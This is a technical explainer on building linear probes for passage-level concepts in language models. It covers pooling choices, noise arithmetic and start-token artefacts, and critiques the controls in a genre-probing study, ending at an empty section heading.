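# Linear probes for concepts spread over many tokens in language models

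## What it means to probe for a concept that no single token carries

A linear probe is a simple classifier that researchers train on a neural network's internal activations to test whether they carry information about some property of the input. The network's weights stay fixed. In large language models, the property may be the truth of a statement, the sentiment of a review or the harmfulness of a request. The probe is usually a single direction in activation space. The researcher projects an activation onto that direction and treats a high value as evidence for the property.

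A language model produces a separate activation vector for each token at every layer. If a property belongs to a single word, the researcher can use the vector at that word's token. But sentiment, genre, rhetorical intent and character traits belong to whole passages. A 400-token review yields 400 vectors at each layer, some of which may be irrelevant to the property being probed. Reducing these vectors to a single vector or score is called pooling. Agarwal (2026) notes in *PoolBench*, a benchmark for pooling, that researchers who build concept directions typically use the final token or the average of all tokens without testing alternatives.

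### Tokens, layers and the residual stream

A token is a unit from the model's fixed vocabulary, such as a short word, a piece of a longer word or a punctuation mark. The model turns each token into a vector, its embedding, with hundreds of entries in small models and up to tens of thousands in large ones. These vectors then pass through a stack of layers. Each layer adds its output to the vector, so the vector after any layer is the original embedding plus the outputs of all the layers so far. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls this running sum the residual stream. "Activation" here means the residual-stream vector at one token position after one layer.

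A layer has a feed-forward part, which works on each position separately, and an attention part, which copies information from the vector at one token into the vector at another. Attention therefore lets the activation at a full stop hold information about the whole sentence before it.

Models that generate text token by token use causal attention, in which each position receives information only from itself and earlier positions. The activation at the tenth token of a review is therefore the same whatever the reviewer wrote after it. *Repetition Improves Language Model Embeddings* (Springer, Kotha and colleagues, 2024) illustrates this with two sentences that open with "She loves summer". One continues "but dislikes the heat", the other "for the warm evenings". The activations over the shared opening are identical, so any average that includes them makes the two sentences look more alike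 than they are.

To get around this limit, Springer and colleagues also gave Mistral-7B each sentence twice in a row and averaged the token vectors from only the opening of the second copy, where tokens can draw on all of the first copy. The average was now usually more similar to that of a sentence with a paraphrased ending than to that of one with an unrelated ending. So the model can represent information about the whole sentence at its early words, provided it has already processed the sentence once.

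Probing normally uses a single copy of the passage, so the passage's label may not fit its early tokens. If the first line of a sarcastic review looks sincere, for example, an activation computed from that line alone can reasonably encode "sincere".

### A direction and a score

A linear probe consists of a vector *w* with as many entries as an activation, plus a threshold if a yes-or-no answer is needed. The score of an activation *h* is the dot product *w* · *h*, found by multiplying the two vectors entry by entry and adding up the results.

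Researchers often grade such scores by AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen positive example scores higher than a randomly chosen negative one. If three positive texts score 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4, and three negative texts score 0.5, 0.3 and 0.1, the positive text scores higher in eight of the nine possible pairs, so the AUROC is 8/9, or about 0.89. Random scoring would give about 0.5. AUROC depends only on the ranking, so it needs no threshold, but it also doesn't detect a shift in all the scores. A probe can rank new texts perfectly and still raise false alarms on most of them, because they all score above a threshold chosen on older data.

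The cheapest way to obtain *w* is to subtract two averages:

*w* = μ₊ − μ₋

The difference-of-means direction is μ₊ − μ₋, where μ₊ is the mean activation of the texts with the concept and μ₋ is the mean activation of the texts without it. Computing it takes no iterative training. When the examples are passages, each mean is the average of the vectors that the pooling rule returns for the passages.

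The same idea extends to K categories, say news, fiction, legal text and so on. Each category gets the direction

*w*ₖ = μₖ − μ̄

where μₖ is the mean of category k and μ̄ is the grand mean, the average of the K category means. A direction that stands for membership in a category in this way is a categorical direction. With two categories the formula gives half the old difference for one category and its negative for the other, so nothing has changed except the scale. The K vectors always add up to zero. Any one of them therefore follows from the rest, and together they span at most K − 1 dimensions: a line for two categories, a plane for three. Henry (2026), in *The Concept Allocation Zone*, describes a large example, in which researchers averaged the activations of Anthropic's model Claude Sonnet 4.5 over stories for each of 171 emotions and subtracted the mean across emotions. Those directions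 can fill 170 dimensions at most. They are also relative to the list. Add a category and the grand mean will generally move, and every direction with it.

Difference of means ignores how widely the activations scatter within each class. The Fisher discriminant, which goes back to R. A. Fisher's work of 1936, takes the scatter into account:

*w* = Σ⁻¹(μ₊ − μ₋)

where Σ is the within-class covariance matrix, which records how much the activations vary around their own class mean and how the entries vary together. A toy case with two entries shows the effect. Let the class means differ by 2 in both entries, and let the within-class variance be 1 in the first entry and 9 in the second, with no correlation. Difference of means weights the entries equally. The gap between the average scores is then 1.26 standard deviations, which for bell-shaped scores means an AUROC of 0.81. Fisher's formula weights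 the quiet entry nine times as heavily as the noisy one. The gap grows to 2.11 standard deviations and the AUROC to 0.93.

Σ has to be estimated from data, but an activation has thousands of entries and a dataset often has fewer examples than that. When it does, the estimated matrix has no inverse. In *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, Sadeghi and Becker (2026) use the common fix of adding a constant to the diagonal. The larger the constant, the closer the resulting direction is to the plain difference of means.

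Logistic regression, the other common probe, adjusts *w* until the predicted probabilities fit the labels. Sadeghi and Becker point out that if both classes are Gaussian with the same covariance, its direction approaches Fisher's as the number of examples grows without limit. If there are fewer examples than dimensions and the classes are perfectly separable, its direction instead approaches the one with the widest margin between the classes as the penalty on large weights shrinks to zero.

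*The Geometry of Truth* (Marks and Tegmark, 2023) is an early study of difference of means as a probe for language models. Li and colleagues had already used a shift along the difference of means to intervene in a model. Marks and Tegmark collected simple true and false statements, such as "The city of [city] is in [country]", and trained several kinds of probe on the activations of Meta's LLaMA-2 models. On datasets the probes weren't trained on, difference of means did worse than logistic regression in the smallest model and about as well in the two larger ones.

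Marks and Tegmark found a bigger difference between the two probes when they used the directions for steering. Steering a model means adding a direction to its activations while it computes, replacing *h* with *h* + *a w* for some strength *a*, to change what it writes. They shifted the activations of false statements about Spanish vocabulary and measured how far the model's output moved, on a scale where 0 means no effect and 1 means that the model labels the false statements true as confidently as it does true ones. In the 13-billion-parameter model, with both directions trained on the statements about cities, difference of means scored 0.77 and logistic regression 0.13, although the two probes classified the Spanish statements with very similar accuracy. In the 70-billion-parameter model, the scores in the same condition were much closer, at 0.58 and 0.55. Good detection alone is therefore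 weak evidence about how strongly a direction affects the model's output, because a probe can use anything that correlates with the label.

### Names, markers and diffuse properties

The term "multi-token concept" covers quite different things. One is a name that takes several tokens. Gong, Huang and Wang (2026), in *Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs*, point out that "black hole" and "black coffee" share their first token, and that averaging the vectors of the separate tokens gives the same result for "black hole" and "hole black". Their method places the name in a fixed prompt that asks the model to keep a concept in mind, adds a neutral sentence about the capital of France, and builds a vector for the name from the activations over that sentence. To test the method, they took 500 words that are single tokens in all five models they tested, split each word in two (*air* + *port*),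 and checked which of the 500 original word directions the new vector resembled most. The right word came first in 98.0 to 99.8% of cases, compared with at most 66.8% for vectors built from the first fragment or from the average of both. Splitting ordinary words is artificial, but it isolates the difficulty of combining the pieces into one concept. A name still has a definite place in the text, and the model has read all of it by its last token.

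Hedging is spread over several tokens. A 400-token passage, for example, may hedge only because it contains "perhaps", "may" and "it seems". Agarwal treats seven of the 17 concepts in *PoolBench* as carried by specific surface markers, including hedging, contrast, conditionality and the density of negations. For these concepts, the negative examples are the positive passages rewritten with the markers removed or replaced, so the two versions share nearly all their words. A probe can therefore separate them only by using the few positions where they differ, or later positions to which attention has carried the information.

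Word choice, sentence length and layout each contribute a little to academic tone or bureaucratic style, and a reader can delete any one sentence without changing the tone of the rest. Because rewriting a few words would not remove the tone, Agarwal drew the negatives for these concepts from separate sources and required at least three source domains per concept, to stop a probe from succeeding on subject vocabulary. This is a weaker safeguard than rewriting, because texts from different sources can differ in topic as well as tone, and a linear probe will use either difference.

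There is no sharp boundary between properties marked by a single token and properties spread over many. A review can be negative because of one word ("unwatchable") or because of two hundred mildly negative ones, and a dataset of reviews will contain both kinds. The signal can also be spread differently over the activations than over the words, since attention may have gathered evidence from many tokens at a single position.

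### Four ways to read a passage

Let *h*₁, …, *h*ₙ be the activations at the *n* tokens of a passage, all from the same layer. Four interpretations of probing for a concept across these tokens cover most of the literature. *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (2025) defines all four, along with some variants.

| Reading | Score of the passage |
| --- | --- |
| Last token | *w* · *h*ₙ |
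| Mean | (*w* · *h*₁ + … + *w* · *h*ₙ) / *n* |
| Maximum | the largest of *w* · *h*₁, …, *w* · *h*ₙ |
| Learned weights | *a*₁(*v* · *h*₁) + … + *a*ₙ(*v* · *h*ₙ) |

The last-token reading depends on the model having gathered the relevant information by the end of the text. Marks and Tegmark found positions where this seems to happen. They swapped single activations between a run on a true statement and a run on a false one, and the swaps that shifted the model's verdict included those at the statement's final word and at the full stop after it. A summary token is a token where the model has collected information from the preceding text. The choice of last token matters, because when activations were taken at the final word instead of the full stop, statements sometimes grouped by that word, so those ending in "China" clustered together whether true or false.

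When a probe uses the mean over tokens, averaging the activations and then scoring the result gives the same value as scoring each token and averaging the scores, because the dot product is linear. Averaging dilutes the signal when few tokens carry it.

For the maximum, the order of pooling and scoring does matter. The usual version scores every token and keeps the highest score, which may be a stray one. *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples* (2026) instead lists a version that takes the maximum of each activation entry across tokens, then scores the result. If two tokens have activations (3, 0) and (0, 3) and the direction is *w* = (1, −1), the token scores are 3 and −3, so the usual maximum is 3. The entry-by-entry maximum is (3, 3), which occurs at neither token, and its score is 0.

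A probe with learned weights, or attention probe, has two trained vectors. The vector *v* does the scoring. The vector *q* sets the weight of each token, through the softmax function:

*a*ₜ = exp(*q* · *h*ₜ) / (exp(*q* · *h*₁) + … + exp(*q* · *h*ₙ))

The weights are positive and add up to 1. If *q* is zero, every token gets the same weight and the result is the mean. If *q* is a very large multiple of *v*, nearly all the weight falls on the highest-scoring token and the result approaches the maximum. Training can also produce something between the two or something different from both, but it has twice as many numbers to fit. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) points out that the weights depend on the activations, so the passage score is no longer a linear function of them.

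A researcher chooses how to read the activations twice, once when computing the direction from training passages and again when using it to score a new passage. The two choices can differ, as when the researcher computes the direction from averaged activations but then scores each token in a new passage separately and keeps the highest score.

The token position used to compute a direction can even determine which concept it represents. In *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025) found that in three chat models, activations at the last token of the user's instruction group mainly by whether the request is harmful, while those at the end of the fixed template text that follows it group mainly by whether the model refuses. In Llama 2, the difference-of-means directions from the two positions had an average cosine similarity of only about 0.1, where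 1 means the same direction and 0 means a right angle.

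## How averaging, taking the maximum and reading the last token change the signal

Given a direction *w*, averaging, taking the maximum and reading the last token all start from the same token scores. They differ in how much of the signal and how much of the noise reaches the passage's final score. A researcher can work out most of these differences with arithmetic before training a probe.

### Averaging before or after scoring

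Because the dot product is linear, the score of a passage's average activation *h̄* equals the average of its token scores:

*w* · *h̄* = *w* · (*h*₁ + … + *h*ₙ) / *n* = (*w* · *h*₁ + … + *w* · *h*ₙ) / *n*

A researcher can therefore store one averaged vector per passage and try any number of directions on it later.

The equality holds only for linear scores. A logistic probe converts its score into a probability with an S-shaped function, so averaging the probabilities can give a different result from averaging the scores first. If two tokens score 4 and −2, their probabilities are 0.98 and 0.12, which average to 0.55. Their average score, 1, corresponds to a probability of 0.73.

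The maximum score can't be computed from the average activation, because the highest-scoring token depends on the direction. Suppose two tokens have activations (3, 1) and (1, 2). The first token scores highest on the direction (1, 0), with 3, and the second scores highest on (0, 1), with 2. The average activation, (2, 1.5), scores only 2 and 1.5 on these directions. Trying many directions with the maximum therefore requires keeping every token's activation.

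### Dilution and shared noise

Suppose a text has 100 tokens, and each token's score contains noise with a standard deviation of 1. The concept either raises the scores of 5 tokens by 2 each or raises all 100 scores by 0.3. Let *d′* be the gap between the average scores of texts with and without the concept, measured in standard deviations of the score.

Averaging shrinks the gap in the first version to 5 × 2 / 100 = 0.1. If the noise is independent from token to token, averaging also shrinks its standard deviation to 1/√100 = 0.1, so *d′* is 1.0. Each of the five strong tokens would be easy to spot on its own, with a *d′* of 2, but the other 95 add only noise to the average. In the second version the gap stays at 0.3, so *d′* is 3.0. If the scores are normally distributed, these *d′* values correspond to AUROCs of 0.76 for the first version and 0.98 for the second.

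The dilution caused by averaging can be useful for measuring how much of a text concerns a topic. In *Measuring Concept Content in Text from LLM Activations*, Hazenoot, Ren and Zohrehvand (2026) trained probes on single sentences from company reports and news, labelled for environmental, social or governance content. They assembled ten-sentence paragraphs with between zero and ten sentences on the topic. Across four models and three topics, the rank correlation between the number of topic sentences and the mean-pooled score ranged from 0.82 to 0.93. With the pooling rule that had classified single sentences best in each case, the correlation ranged from 0.61 to 0.89. One topic sentence in ten moves the mean about a tenth as far as ten do. This makes the mean good for measuring how much of a paragraph is on topic but bad for finding a lone topic sentence, which a threshold set on single sentences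 could easily miss.

The assumption of independent noise is generous. Two reviews with the same sentiment can differ in topic, author and register, and each of these can raise or lower the score of every token in a review. Suppose the noise at any two tokens of a text has correlation ρ. The variance of the average is then the sum of *n* variances of 1 and *n*(*n* − 1) covariances of ρ, divided by *n*²:

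variance of the mean = (1 + (*n* − 1)ρ) / *n*

With *n* = 100 and ρ = 0.1, the variance of the average is 0.109, so its standard deviation is about 0.33, compared with 0.1 for independent tokens. This lowers *d′* from 1.0 to 0.30 and from 3.0 to 0.91. Averaging the 100 tokens reduces noise about as much as averaging nine independent ones.

A longer text hardly helps, because averaging can't remove noise that all the tokens share. Suppose each token's noise has a variance of 1, of which ρ is shared across the passage and 1 − ρ is independent for each token. As the number of tokens *n* grows, averaging removes the independent part but leaves the shared part unchanged. With ρ = 0.1, the standard deviation of the average never drops below √0.1, or about 0.32, so a uniform shift of 0.3 can't produce a *d′* above 0.95 however long the text is.

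Activations at different positions in a text resemble each other. *Deep Latents, Long Memory* (2026) measured the correlation between activations at various distances apart and found it stronger in deeper layers, both in ordinary language and in artificial text with a known hierarchy of hidden variables. Removing from the activations the variables that persist over long stretches weakened the correlations significantly, while removing a variable that doesn't persist did not. In ordinary text, topic, register and passage-level concepts are plausible examples of persistent variables. Sentiment's persistence lets a probe find it at many tokens, but unrelated properties can persist across the same tokens too.

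These measurements don't give the value of ρ for a particular probe, because they concern whole activation vectors, while the noise that matters to a probe is the variation along *w* among texts with the same label. Correlation also usually weakens with distance, so averaging over a long text removes more noise than it would if the correlation stayed constant. If neighbouring tokens had correlation 0.9, tokens two apart 0.81, and so on, averaging 100 tokens would reduce noise as much as averaging about six independent ones, and 1,000 tokens would be equivalent to about 53. The pattern of correlation may also change along a text. *Priors in Time* (2025) checks for this by taking tokens spaced through a sequence and comparing each with the tokens 5 to 20 positions before it.

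More training passages give a better estimate of the direction, because topics and authors average out of μ₊ and μ₋ if they aren't tied to the label. But a new passage still has one topic and one author, which add noise shared by its tokens to the score. A direction that avoids this shared noise can help, and Fisher's formula aims for one when Σ is computed from the averaged vectors.

### The maximum grows with length

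Taking the maximum avoids dilution, since 95 uninformative tokens can't lower the highest score. But one of them can, by chance, score higher than the tokens that carry the concept. If the token scores in a text without the concept are independent draws from a standard normal distribution, the highest score rises with the text's length, averaging about 1.5 for 10 tokens, 2.5 for 100 and 3.2 for 1,000.

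Applying both readings to the two versions of the illustration gives these approximate AUROCs:

| Signal | Noise between tokens | Mean | Maximum |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5 tokens shift by 2 | independent | 0.76 | 0.85 |
| 5 tokens shift by 2 | correlation 0.1 | 0.58 | 0.83 |
| 100 tokens shift by 0.3 | independent | 0.98 | 0.70 |
| 100 tokens shift by 0.3 | correlation 0.1 | 0.74 | 0.66 |

The maximum works better than the mean when few tokens carry the signal, but worse when all of them do. Noise shared across tokens hurts the mean much more, because averaging had reduced the independent noise to 0.1 and a shared part of 0.32 is large next to that, while the maximum was already noisy. Earlier work on image networks found a similar rule. *What Do We Understand About Convolutional Networks?* (2018) reviews a theoretical comparison in which maximum pooling suited very sparse features and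 the number of pooled values affected the result.

All the texts in the table have 100 tokens. When lengths vary, the maximum is less reliable because it tends to rise with length even when the concept is absent. The expected maximum is 3.25 in a 100-token text where the concept shifts 5 tokens' scores by 2, and 3.24 in a 1,000-token text without the concept. A threshold that works on short texts will therefore flag many long ones just because they are long. These figures assume independent, normally distributed noise. The maximum grows more slowly with length if token scores are correlated, and faster if extreme scores occasionally occur.

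One compromise is to average over short stretches and then take the highest average. *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* includes such a probe, with a sliding window of 40 tokens. If the five shifted tokens in the illustration were adjacent and the noise independent, a window covering exactly those five would have a *d′* of about 4.5. A 40-token window containing them would have a *d′* of only about 1.6, because the other 35 tokens would dilute the signal. The method works best when the relevant tokens are close together and the researcher has some idea of how long the stretch is.

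### What reaches the last token

Reading only the last token doesn't average away any noise. In the illustration, if the last token shifts by 0.3 like all the others, *d′* is 0.3. To match the *d′* of the mean under independent noise, it would have to shift by 3. Attention can gather enough evidence at the last token to produce that shift, but the probe doesn't ensure that it will. If the concept wasn't useful for predicting the next token, the last activation may contain little information about it.

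Longer texts are harder to represent in a single vector. *Hierarchical Token Prepending* (2025) addresses this problem in text embeddings, which are vectors that represent whole texts for search and comparison. The quality of last-token embeddings fell sharply as inputs grew, while averaged embeddings held up better. The paper also derives an upper limit on how much a small change at one input token can alter the final vector. With a last-token reading, the change has to reach the last position through the attention layers. With an average, it can also affect the vector through the token's own activation and through every other position that attends to the token. An upper limit doesn't prove that the last token has lost a particular concept. Embedding quality also covers many properties, so one strongly represented concept may survive where finer detail doesn't.

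### Fitting a direction at one position and scoring at another

A probe can perform worse when its direction is fitted with one way of reading activations and new texts are scored with another. Sadeghi and Becker note that a direction fitted at last tokens reflects the class means and scatter at those tokens, while activations in the middle of a text have their own means and scatter.

Suppose a researcher fits a direction at full stops, and nouns score 3 points higher than full stops along it, whatever the text's label. The probe may work perfectly at full stops. But if the researcher scores every token and keeps the highest score, that score will nearly always come from a noun, in both positive and negative texts. Sadeghi and Becker measured a loss of this general kind when they scored every token with a last-token direction. An average over the text is less affected, because the extra 3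 points per noun raise every text's average by about the same amount, as long as the texts have similar shares of nouns.

Dilution also makes the estimated direction less accurate. In a version of the 100-token example, each activation has 4,000 entries, with independent noise of standard deviation 1 in every entry at every token. The concept shifts only one entry. The researcher averages the activations over each text, then subtracts one class's mean from the other's, using 1,000 texts per class. If 5 tokens shift by 2, the difference vector has a signal of 0.1 in the right entry. The remaining noise has a standard deviation of only about 0.0045 in each entry, but over 4,000 entries it adds up to a vector of length 0.28. The cosine similarity between the estimated and true directions is therefore only about 0.33. If all tokens shift by 0.3, the similarity is 0.73.

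Scoring single tokens with the first of these directions would recover only a third of the shift at the five informative tokens, 0.67 instead of 2, with the same noise. A researcher who fits a probe on averages and then scores with the maximum may therefore blame the maximum for errors that come from fitting on averages. More training texts, or labels that mark which tokens carry the concept, would improve the direction.

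### Counting passages or counting tokens

There are two ways to compute a class mean from all the tokens in a set of passages. One is to average within each passage and then average the results, so every passage counts equally. The other is to put all the tokens of a class together and average once, so every token counts equally. For *P* passages, where passage *i* has *n*ᵢ tokens and average activation *h̄*ᵢ, the two means are

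per passage: μ = (*h̄*₁ + … + *h̄*ₚ) / *P*

per token: μ = (*n*₁*h̄*₁ + … + *n*ₚ*h̄*ₚ) / (*n*₁ + … + *n*ₚ)

The per-passage mean and the per-token mean agree if all passages have the same length. If nine reviews have 100 tokens each and a tenth has 900, the long review makes up a tenth of the per-passage mean and half of the per-token mean. If it is also the only hotel review among restaurant reviews, the per-token direction will point partly towards hotels.

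*HarmThoughts* (2026), a benchmark for finding harmful behaviour in the reasoning that models write before answering, applies the first method to sentences. It averages the activations over each sentence's tokens, then subtracts the mean for the negative sentences from the mean for the positive ones.

The long review supplies nine times as many activations as the short one, but shared noise makes most of the extra tokens redundant. With a correlation of 0.1, 900 tokens from one review carry as much information as 9.9 independent tokens, and 100 tokens carry as much as 9.2, so the two reviews should get nearly equal weight. Weighting reviews by token count makes more sense if the probe will later judge tokens one at a time and long texts will supply most of them.

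Even when every token has equal weight in the average, a probe can use text length as a cue. Suppose the first ten tokens of any text have unusual activations because the model has little context there. They make up 10% of the average in a 100-token text and 2.5% in a 400-token text. If the positive texts are generally longer, the difference of means will contain some of the contrast between early and late tokens, and the probe will partly measure length. This will raise its score on test data with the same imbalance. Matching the lengths of the two classes, or cutting all texts to the same number of tokens, removes this cue.

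### The oversized first token

Many language models place a special start token before every input. Under causal attention, this token can't attend to the text that follows, so its activation is the same for every input. That activation can also be very large. *Where does Absolute Position come from in decoder-only Transformers?* (2026) measured activations over eight prompts in Llama-3.2-3B and Mistral-7B. In both models, the start token's vector in the middle layers was about 14 times as long as a typical vector at later positions, and its length was the same for all eight prompts.

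If a typical token vector has length 1, the start token's vector has length 14 and adds a fixed vector of length 14/*n* to the average of an *n*-token text, which is 0.28 for 50 tokens and 0.07 for 200. If the texts of both classes have the same lengths, this contribution cancels when the researcher subtracts one class mean from the other. If positive texts have 50 tokens and negative texts have 200, a component of length 0.21 remains that reflects only text length. This component may well be larger than the concept's, because the other tokens' vectors point in many directions and partly cancel in the average, while the start token's vector is the same in every text.

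The same token can make the maximum useless. If its activation scores higher along *w* than any other token's in every text, all texts get the same score and the AUROC is 0.5.

A few entries account for the large size of some activation vectors. Sun, Chen and colleagues (2024) found in *Massive Activations in Large Language Models* that at most four of the roughly 40,000 activations in one layer of LLaMA2-7B were extreme for a short input. The largest was about 2,000, while the median magnitude was about 0.2. Setting these four values to zero reduced the model's average accuracy on five tasks from 69% to 37%, but replacing them with their averages over other texts didn't change accuracy. The model depends on these values, but they act as constants and give a probe almost no information about the text.

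In LLaMA2-13B, the extreme values appeared only at the first token. In LLaMA2-7B they also appeared at the first full stop or line break, and in Mistral-7B at several kinds of punctuation and some words such as "and". Leaving the first token out of an average is therefore not always enough. In LLaMA2-7B, the average would still include the extreme values at the first full stop or line break, so it can separate texts by whether they contain either one.

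The layer also matters. In *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink*, Sun, Canziani and colleagues (2026) found the extreme values in Llama and Qwen models only in intermediate layers. In Qwen3 8B, layer 7 of 36 creates them and the last two layers cancel them out. Researchers often take activations for probes from the layers in between.

The usual remedy is to let the model process the start token and then leave its activation out. *Interpretable Symptom Vectors for Depression in a Large Language Model* (2026) describes discarding the start token's activation at every layer of Gemma-3-27B before any analysis. Another option is to scale every token's vector to the same length before averaging. *The Residual Stream's Effective Depth* (2026) shows how much such choices can matter, though for a measure of depth rather than a probe. In Gemma-3-12b, the first position had 11 times the usual norm at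 one layer. The measured gap from a reference value was −17% by default, but between +27% and +42% with any of the controls for large first-position norms, including rescaling.

Removing the start token from the input is riskier. *A Refined Analysis of Massive Activations in LLMs* (2025) found that this made the extreme values disappear in three older Gemma models and shrink in Gemma 3, but it made all the Gemma models worse at predicting text. Excluding only special tokens from the average may not be enough for models trained without a start token. *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?* (2025) found that in these models the attention sink, a token that draws a large share of attention regardless of its meaning, formed at whatever token came first. Attention sinks often coincide with the extreme values, so the average may still include those values.

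Some designs largely avoid the problem. In *Attention Sinks as Spectral Spikes* (2026), adding a learned gate to the attention output in Pythia-410M cut the largest activation entry from 17,536, at the first token, to 378. Because models differ this much, plotting the activation norm against position at the chosen layer helps in deciding which tokens to leave out.

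## Genre of a paragraph: averaged activations and the untrained-model control

A paragraph can be narrative or instructional without any single word making it so. In *Beyond Tokens in Language Models*, Benito-Rodriguez, Nasufi and colleagues (2025) tested whether a probe can identify a paragraph's genre from its average activation. They used Mistral-7B, an open-weight model with 7 billion parameters, and repeated the experiment on a copy with random weights. An untrained copy is a common control, but it rules out less than the paper claims.

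### Labelled chunks and macro F1

The first dataset consists of text written by the instruction-tuned version of Mistral-7B. The researchers wrote 68 prompts and had the model generate more like them, for a total of 669. The model answered each with up to 500 tokens. GPT-4 Turbo then split the answers into chunks, mostly paragraphs, and labelled each chunk as instructional, explanatory, speech, narrative or code. Human reviewers removed the chunks they considered mislabelled. The paper gives a total of 3,914 chunks, but its counts for the five categories add up to 3,238. GPT-4 Turbo could also label a chunk "other", which may explain the difference.

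The second dataset comes from the Corpus of Online Registers of English (CORE), a large collection of web texts annotated by genre. Benito-Rodriguez and colleagues merged its categories into eight, including news report, opinion and personal blog, and gave each text a single label.

They averaged the activations over each chunk at every layer, both in the residual stream and at the outputs of the attention and feed-forward parts. They then trained a range of off-the-shelf classifiers on 80% of the data and tested them on the rest.

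The paper grades the classifiers by macro F1. For one category, precision is the share of texts given that label that really belong to it, and recall is the share of texts belonging to it that the classifier finds. F1 combines the two:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Macro F1 is the unweighted average of the F1 scores of all categories, so rare categories count as much as common ones. Of the 23,323 texts in the CORE data, 6,992 are news reports and only 214 are instructional texts. A classifier that labels every text a news report is right 30% of the time. Its F1 is 0.46 for news reports and 0 for the other seven categories, so its macro F1 is 0.06.

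The best macro F1 was 0.98 on the generated chunks and 0.71 on CORE, and scores rose with depth in the model. Benito-Rodriguez and colleagues attribute the lower CORE score to its larger number of categories and their similarity. Inconsistent labels may also lower the score. *The GINCO Training Dataset for Web Genre Identification of Documents* (2022) cites an agreement of 0.66 between annotators on CORE's eight main categories, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance. A CORE text can also belong to several genres, according to *Beyond the English Web* (2021), so a probe can lose points for choosing a defensible label that differs from the assigned one.

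The score of 0.98 probably overstates how well the probe recognises genre. Code is easy to recognise by its brackets and indentation, and removing mislabelled chunks may have removed many of the hard cases. Each prompt also produced about six chunks, and the paper doesn't mention keeping chunks of the same text together when splitting the data. If the split was random, nearly every test chunk has another chunk from the same text in the training set. One of the paper's examples is a story about an inventor called Archimedes, with four narrative chunks and one explanatory chunk. A probe that had learned to associate his name with narrative would classify four of the five correctly.

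The researchers call their probes linear in the paper's conclusion, but they ran the classifiers with Lazy Predict, a software library that also includes nonlinear methods such as decision trees and nearest neighbours. They also didn't compute a difference-of-means direction for any genre. The study therefore shows that a classifier can recover genre labels from averaged activations, but it doesn't identify a "narrative" direction that someone could compare with others or use for steering.

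### What random weights leave intact

Benito-Rodriguez and colleagues reason that if probes do better on the trained model than on the random one, they "do not rely on spurious correlation" but on true representations. The random model is a useful baseline because its activations still contain a lot of information about the text.

A model with random weights gives each token in its vocabulary a fixed vector. Suppose these vectors have length 1 and point in random directions in 4,096 dimensions, the width of Mistral-7B. Take a 100-token text in which "the" occurs five times and 95 other tokens occur once each. The dot product of the text's average vector with the vector for "the" is about 0.05, with noise of about 0.0015. For a token that occurs once it is about 0.01, and for an absent token about 0, both with noise of about 0.0017. A single occurrence therefore raises the dot product by roughly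 six standard deviations of the noise. This means the average vector can be used to recover nearly all of the text's tokens and their frequencies, but not their order.

The random layers above add to these vectors, which makes the list harder to recover but doesn't remove it. A probe can still learn that semicolons suggest code and "preheat" suggests instructions. *The Signs Were Always There* (2026) reports a similar effect in a search for interpretable features in single activation entries. The search scored 0.844 on the trained Mistral 7B and 0.679 on a random-weight version, where 0.5 is chance. The paper attributes the random-weight model's above-chance score to similarities between input embeddings that survive the random layers.

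Beating such a baseline is evidence that training added something useful for the task. But the gap between the trained and random models also depends on how badly the random model does. *Transformers Are Born Biased* (2026) found that token representations contract in a randomly initialised transformer. If this makes words harder to tell apart in deeper layers, the gap will grow with depth even if the trained model's representation of genre doesn't improve.

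The genre paper shows its control scores only as curves in a plot. The team's post on the project, *modelling trajectories interim results*, is much less favourable than the paper. It describes a "surprisingly small gap" between the trained and random models and concludes that the probes seem to rely more on spurious correlations than on meaningful features. That conclusion doesn't strictly follow from a small gap, since the words of a text are legitimate evidence of its genre, but it fits the data better than the claim that the control excludes spurious cues. The post also assigns the 98% to CORE and the 71% to the generated texts, the reverse of the paper.

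### Random labels instead of random weights

Benito-Rodriguez and colleagues call their random model a "control task", a term from *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019). The original control task keeps the trained model and randomises the labels. For part-of-speech probing, Hewitt and Liang gave each distinct word a random tag and used it wherever the word occurred, so "dog" might always be tagged as a preposition. A probe can only learn these labels by memorising a tag for each word. Hewitt and Liang defined a probe's selectivity as its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

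A linear probe on the first layer of ELMo, a language model that predates the large transformers, reached 97.2% accuracy on real part-of-speech tags and 71.2% on random ones. A probe with one hidden layer reached 97.3% and 92.8%. Its selectivity, the gap between the two accuracies, is 4.5 points, compared with 26 for the linear probe, so its slightly higher accuracy on real tags is much weaker evidence of how ELMo represents parts of speech.

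Hewitt and Liang also included an untrained network, which they ran on ELMo's trained word vectors. The linear probe gave these results, in percent:

| Activations | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Untrained network | 96.3 | 75.7 | 20.6 |
| ELMo, first layer | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| ELMo, second layer | 96.6 | 65.2 | 31.4 |

Accuracy alone understates what ELMo's second layer has learned about parts of speech. A probe on that layer is barely more accurate than one on the untrained network, but the random tags show that word identity is harder to recover from the second layer than from the untrained network. The second-layer probe must therefore be relying on something else to reach the same accuracy.

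A low score on random labels shows that the probe is not flexible enough to memorise any set of labels, and a low score on random weights shows that the input words and the untrained architecture are not sufficient. Neither control tests whether the trained model's activations contain some other property that correlates with the label.

Random labels are also awkward to apply to passages. Paragraphs rarely recur the way words do, so if each paragraph gets its own random label, no probe can predict the labels of new paragraphs better than chance. The random label has to belong to something that recurs, such as the source text. If all chunks of the inventor story received the same random genre and a probe could predict it for held-out chunks, the probe would be recognising the story.

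*Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) adapts control tasks to account for position. Its probes predict whether copying an activation from a chain of reasoning into another run will succeed, and success is more common for early positions in the chain. The first control therefore gives all activations at a position the same random label. The second shuffles the real labels among activations at the same position, which preserves any link between position and success. The real probes' AUROC is higher than the second control's by an average of 0.284 in LLaMA 3.1 8B and 0.263 in Qwen 2.5 7B.

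The equivalent for genre would be to shuffle the genre labels among texts on the same topic. A probe that used only topic would do as well on the shuffled labels as on the real ones.

### How topic can beat the random model

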